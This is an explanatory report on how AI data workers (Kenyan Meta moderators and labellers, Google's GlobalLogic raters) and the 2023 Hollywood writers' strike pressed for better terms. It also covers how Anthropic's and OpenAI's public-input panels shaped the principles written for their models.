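### The Kenyan moderators' lawsuits

Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama, which dismissed him in 2019 after he tried to organize a union. In 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. His demands included union rights and a human rights audit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks such cases.

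Sama stopped doing content moderation in early 2023 and laid off its moderators. More than 180 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that took over the work. They said that they had lost their jobs for trying to organize a union and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them, according to Reuters' *Kenya court finds Meta can be sued over moderator layoffs* (2024). Some said they were paid about $414 a month to watch horrific material eight hours a day, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

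Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The courts have mostly rejected this, but very slowly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The labour court lets Motaung's case against Meta proceed |
| June 2023 | A judge calls Meta the "true employer" of the dismissed moderators |
| December 2023 | A judge finds that Meta was not in contempt for failing to pay them |
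| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeals in both cases |
| February 2026 | The labour court postpones rulings in both cases |
| April 2026 | The labour court orders a Meta director to face cross-examination |

Foxglove, which supports the moderators, argued in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that the June 2023 decision could have explosive consequences for outsourcing everywhere. But the decision did not settle whether Meta had treated the moderators unlawfully. The two sides then tried mediation, which collapsed over an offer the moderators considered too low, as DW's *Kenya* (2023) reported.

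The April 2026 order was also procedural. It allowed the moderators' lawyers to question Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, about an affidavit stating that the company had not been involved in hiring or dismissing moderators. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that the court had yet to set a hearing date. In November a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, was still calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026). Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reported that another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings in a separate claim.

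A final victory could bring the moderators compensation and make Meta responsible for its contractors' staff, which would make mistreating them more expensive. But winning on the main claims, which include forced labour, unfair dismissal and damage to mental health, would not give moderators a say in which posts Meta removes or how its AI models behave.

### What happened after annotators spoke out

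Another group of Sama workers complained about a product itself. In February 2026, annotators in Nairobi told Swedish journalists that they had viewed intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations, and customers brought a class action. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and the workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*.

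Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi on 16 April. It said it had tried to keep the Meta contract and that changes to clients' programmes were normal in the industry, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Other annotators now have good reason to fear that speaking to a journalist could lead to hundreds of colleagues losing their jobs, although the timing alone doesn't prove that Meta was punishing the workers.

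The annotators gave the public important information about how Meta handled private recordings, a gain in transparency that Meta had not conceded. They used knowledge that few outsiders had, and didn't need to stop work. They could not easily do it again, because they lost access to the footage once Meta ended the contract.

### Labellers' associations

More than 150 moderators who had worked on services for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI voted in May 2023 to form a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Kenya's data labellers found it harder to form a union. Ten of them instead formed a collective at the end of 2023 and founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025.

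Kenya's Data Labelers Association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had about 800 within months. Its founders had trained thousands of new labellers and still had their contact details. One founder said in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that most members keep their membership secret because they fear losing work. This secrecy makes a public strike very difficult to organize.

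The association wants a code of conduct that would give labellers an employment contract with fair pay, breaks, freedom to organize and psychological support after exposure to harmful material (AFP, 2025). In the same report, OpenAI said it already has strict rules for its subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights, and acts against those that break them. Workers would find that promise more useful if they could see the rules and report breaches without their employer finding out.

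The law may offer some help. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya) reports that a Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. In June 2026 the association joined other groups in asking governments at the International Labour Conference in Geneva for a convention on platform work (The Standard, 2026). That month it also published early results from a survey of data workers' pay and conditions (WageIndicator, *Life After Meta*, 2026). International rules would make it harder for a company to escape one country's labour law by moving the work, if the new host countries had adopted and enforced them.

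### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employs people in the United States to rate and improve the answers of Google's AI products. The Alphabet Workers Union put their number at about 1,800 in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The Nation (2025) put it at about 1,400 in May. Workers began organizing in late 2023, and about 60 had joined the union by early 2024, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. If the workforce was about the same size then as in 2025, 3 or 4 percent of the raters had joined.

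They mainly wanted better and more equal pay, since people doing similar work earned different rates depending on which contractor hired them. They also objected to an order to return to the office, which was hardest on disabled people and those caring for relatives. In April 2025 they published a letter demanding more equal pay.

Workers accused GlobalLogic of suppressing talk about pay, banning internal social channels and dismissing organizers. Ricardo Levario, one of the most prominent organizers, lost his job that February, shortly after sending Hitachi a whistleblower complaint. GlobalLogic said he had broken its policy on social spaces.

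The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US workers' right to organize. The NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) still listed the first complaint as open ten months later. It also lists two more, filed in March and May, the second of which alleges an unlawful dismissal. President Trump dismissed a board member in January, which left the board with too few members to decide cases for most of 2025. GlobalLogic therefore had little to fear from the board while the campaign most needed protection.

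Wired reported that GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people working on Google's AI in August 2025. Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed these workers and were responsible for their working conditions. Internal documents seen by Wired suggested that GlobalLogic was also using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. There is no sign that the campaign has won a union contract or changed how Gemini behaves.

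Workers at other Google contractors have had similar experiences. In 2023, Accenture workers seeking a union election learned that their US team would shrink from about 130 to 40 and that they would have to train their replacements in India and the Philippines, according to Fortune (2023). Staff at another contractor, Cognizant, voted 41 to 0 to unionize. The labour board ruled that Google was jointly their employer, but Google refused to bargain. Its contract with Cognizant ended in 2024, and an appeals court later set the ruling aside because there was no longer anything to bargain about.

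### When working conditions affect the model

Almost all these demands concern pay, job security or health, and meeting them would leave the raters' instructions unchanged. But a few working conditions also affect the model. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers, discusses time pressure, poor training and unclear standards for evaluating their work. A rater with three minutes to compare two long medical answers may well choose the one that sounds more confident. More time, or the right to skip unfamiliar subjects, would make the job less stressful and probably make the model more accurate.

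Raters have occasionally made that argument themselves. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's AI for the contractor Appen, warned the US Congress that rushed reviews could make the Bard chatbot faulty and dangerous. Unions could go further and demand that developers publish their rating instructions, or record how often raters object to them. This would probably cost less than a large pay rise and would also benefit people outside the company. But a union whose members cannot pay their rent will naturally put wages first.

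### The Hollywood writers' strike

Film and television writers in the United States won far stronger terms on AI in 2023. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May and stayed out for 148 days. The studios legally had to bargain with the Guild and did so jointly, so a studio could not simply hand its scripts to a non-union contractor.

Before the strike, the Guild had asked studios not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts and not to train AI on its members' work. By the Guild's account, the studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The agreement that ended the strike went much further:

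- Studios cannot treat AI as a writer, or use its output to reduce a human writer's credit or pay.
- They must tell a writer if material they provide came from AI.
- They cannot require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to with the studio's consent.

The strike almost certainly caused this change, since the studios had refused the same kind of protection in May. It closed late-night shows at once and stopped other productions as finished scripts ran out. Actors began their own strike in July. Warner Bros. Discovery estimated that the two strikes together would reduce its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million.

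The Guild can enforce the terms through arbitration, whereas Kenya's labellers and Google's raters cannot enforce a company's statement about fair treatment that way. But the agreement ran only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to negotiate again to keep the terms.

None of this changed a model's built-in values. The Guild bargained with companies that use AI to make films, and the contract required nothing of AI developers. The demand that came closest to affecting developers was about training AI on the writers' scripts. On that, the writers won only an acknowledgement that the Guild could still argue that this use was unlawful.

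Raters could not easily copy the writers' methods. A television series soon runs out of scripts when its writers strike, but a developer keeps the ratings it has already collected and can buy more from another contractor. The Guild also represented most of the writers who could meet the studios' standards. Even if all of Google's raters at GlobalLogic went on strike, Google would still have its other contractors and its automatic raters.

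### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The group roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website for large online discussions, to vote on short statements and added 1,127 of their own. They cast 38,252 votes.

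The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with support across different groups of voters, and reworded them as principles for training. They left out statements that divided people, such as those about whether the common good should come before individual rights. Most participants could accept the resulting list, but leaving out divisive statements meant the public had no influence on the questions where Americans disagree most.

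The public's principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The public's list put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and the needs of disabled people, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The researchers then trained two small versions of Claude in the same way, one on each list.

The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. Their answers also reflected similar political opinions. The main difference was on a test of social stereotypes, where the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, race and disability. A question on this kind of test might mention a young person and an old person, then ask which of them was forgetful when the text gives no clue.

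That is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable principles without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence of public control, because the researchers chose the first statements and decided which contributions were too similar or unsuitable, and because rewording a statement can change its meaning. A different team might have produced a noticeably different list from the same votes.

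The experiment had one small effect on a released model. Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights, taken from the project, for Claude 3 in March 2024. The public's contribution clearly caused this change, since Anthropic named it as the source. It is harder to tell whether the change lasted, because Anthropic's 2026 constitution is a long explanatory document rather than a list of principles that readers can trace to a panel.

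### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI had run pilot studies in which it asked about 1,000 people to review its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It then recruited about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries for a larger exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). A third of them lived in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

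Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and gave their reasons. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to those rules. Where the two rankings differed, the company looked for a change to the rules that would bring the rankings closer together.

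It searched for such changes in two ways. In one, an AI model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved the match. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern that a model should recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

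People agreed with the AI model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The overall rate probably makes the rules look more popular than they are. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, random choices would match half the time. The model was also trained on human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have ranked answers people like higher even where the rules didn't require it.

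OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest. Many were clarifications of badly worded rules that were already meant to do what participants wanted. OpenAI was least likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules, which neither users nor business customers can override.

OpenAI held back proposals on political content tailored to particular audiences and on erotica for adults. It had reasonable grounds for caution. A single persuasive political message may seem harmless to the person judging it, but a model that could write millions, each aimed at a different voter, could do real damage. Participants also hadn't considered how erotica might affect children or people emotionally dependent on a chatbot. But OpenAI's staff weighed these risks themselves when they could have put them to the participants and asked again. The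 company also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI says the exercise led to changes in its written rules, but the exercise did not show whether the models then behaved differently. The company says it is investing in collective alignment as one way to keep people in control of how AI behaves, but no well-known exercise from 2026 had a public panel rewrite a leading developer's rules.

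### Advice and the power to refuse

Panels dealt more directly with a model's values than any of the workers' campaigns did, because the developer asked participants how the model should behave. But like the developers' other outside advisers, they had no leverage, and most participants probably never met one another. OpenAI chose the questions, translated the answers into rules and decided which to accept.

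A developer could limit its discretion by promising in advance to adopt any proposal with, say, 70 percent support unless it published a specific safety reason for refusing. OpenAI took a partial step by explaining some refusals and releasing the participants' responses. Outsiders can compare those responses with later versions of the Model Spec, but OpenAI risks only embarrassment if it ignores them.

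A strike by raters or labellers would interrupt work the developer is paying for, but the contractors between them and the developer make it hard to organize a large enough group. Workers in Nairobi may not know who is doing the same job in Manila, and secrecy clauses often prevent them from discussing their work. People with rare expertise have a better chance, though they usually need a union less.

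Raters would also need a mandate to demand changes in a model's values. A union of raters represents its members, and the hundreds of millions of people who use the model might want something else. Raters could reasonably insist on enough time to judge an answer honestly, or refuse to train a model to deceive people. They would have a weaker claim to decide the model's position on a disputed political question, where a broad public panel has more legitimacy.

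A new network, Data Workers United, may make it easier for workers to act together across contractors and countries. More than 100 people attended its first online meeting in late November 2026 (Dachwitz, 2026, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*). The network includes data workers from Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Kenya and the United States, and receives money from a philanthropic fund linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Over the next two years it plans to offer training, support workers in disputes with their employers, and hold a global congress in autumn 2027. Its stated aims are better pay, protection and respect, but it has not so far asked for a say in how models behave.
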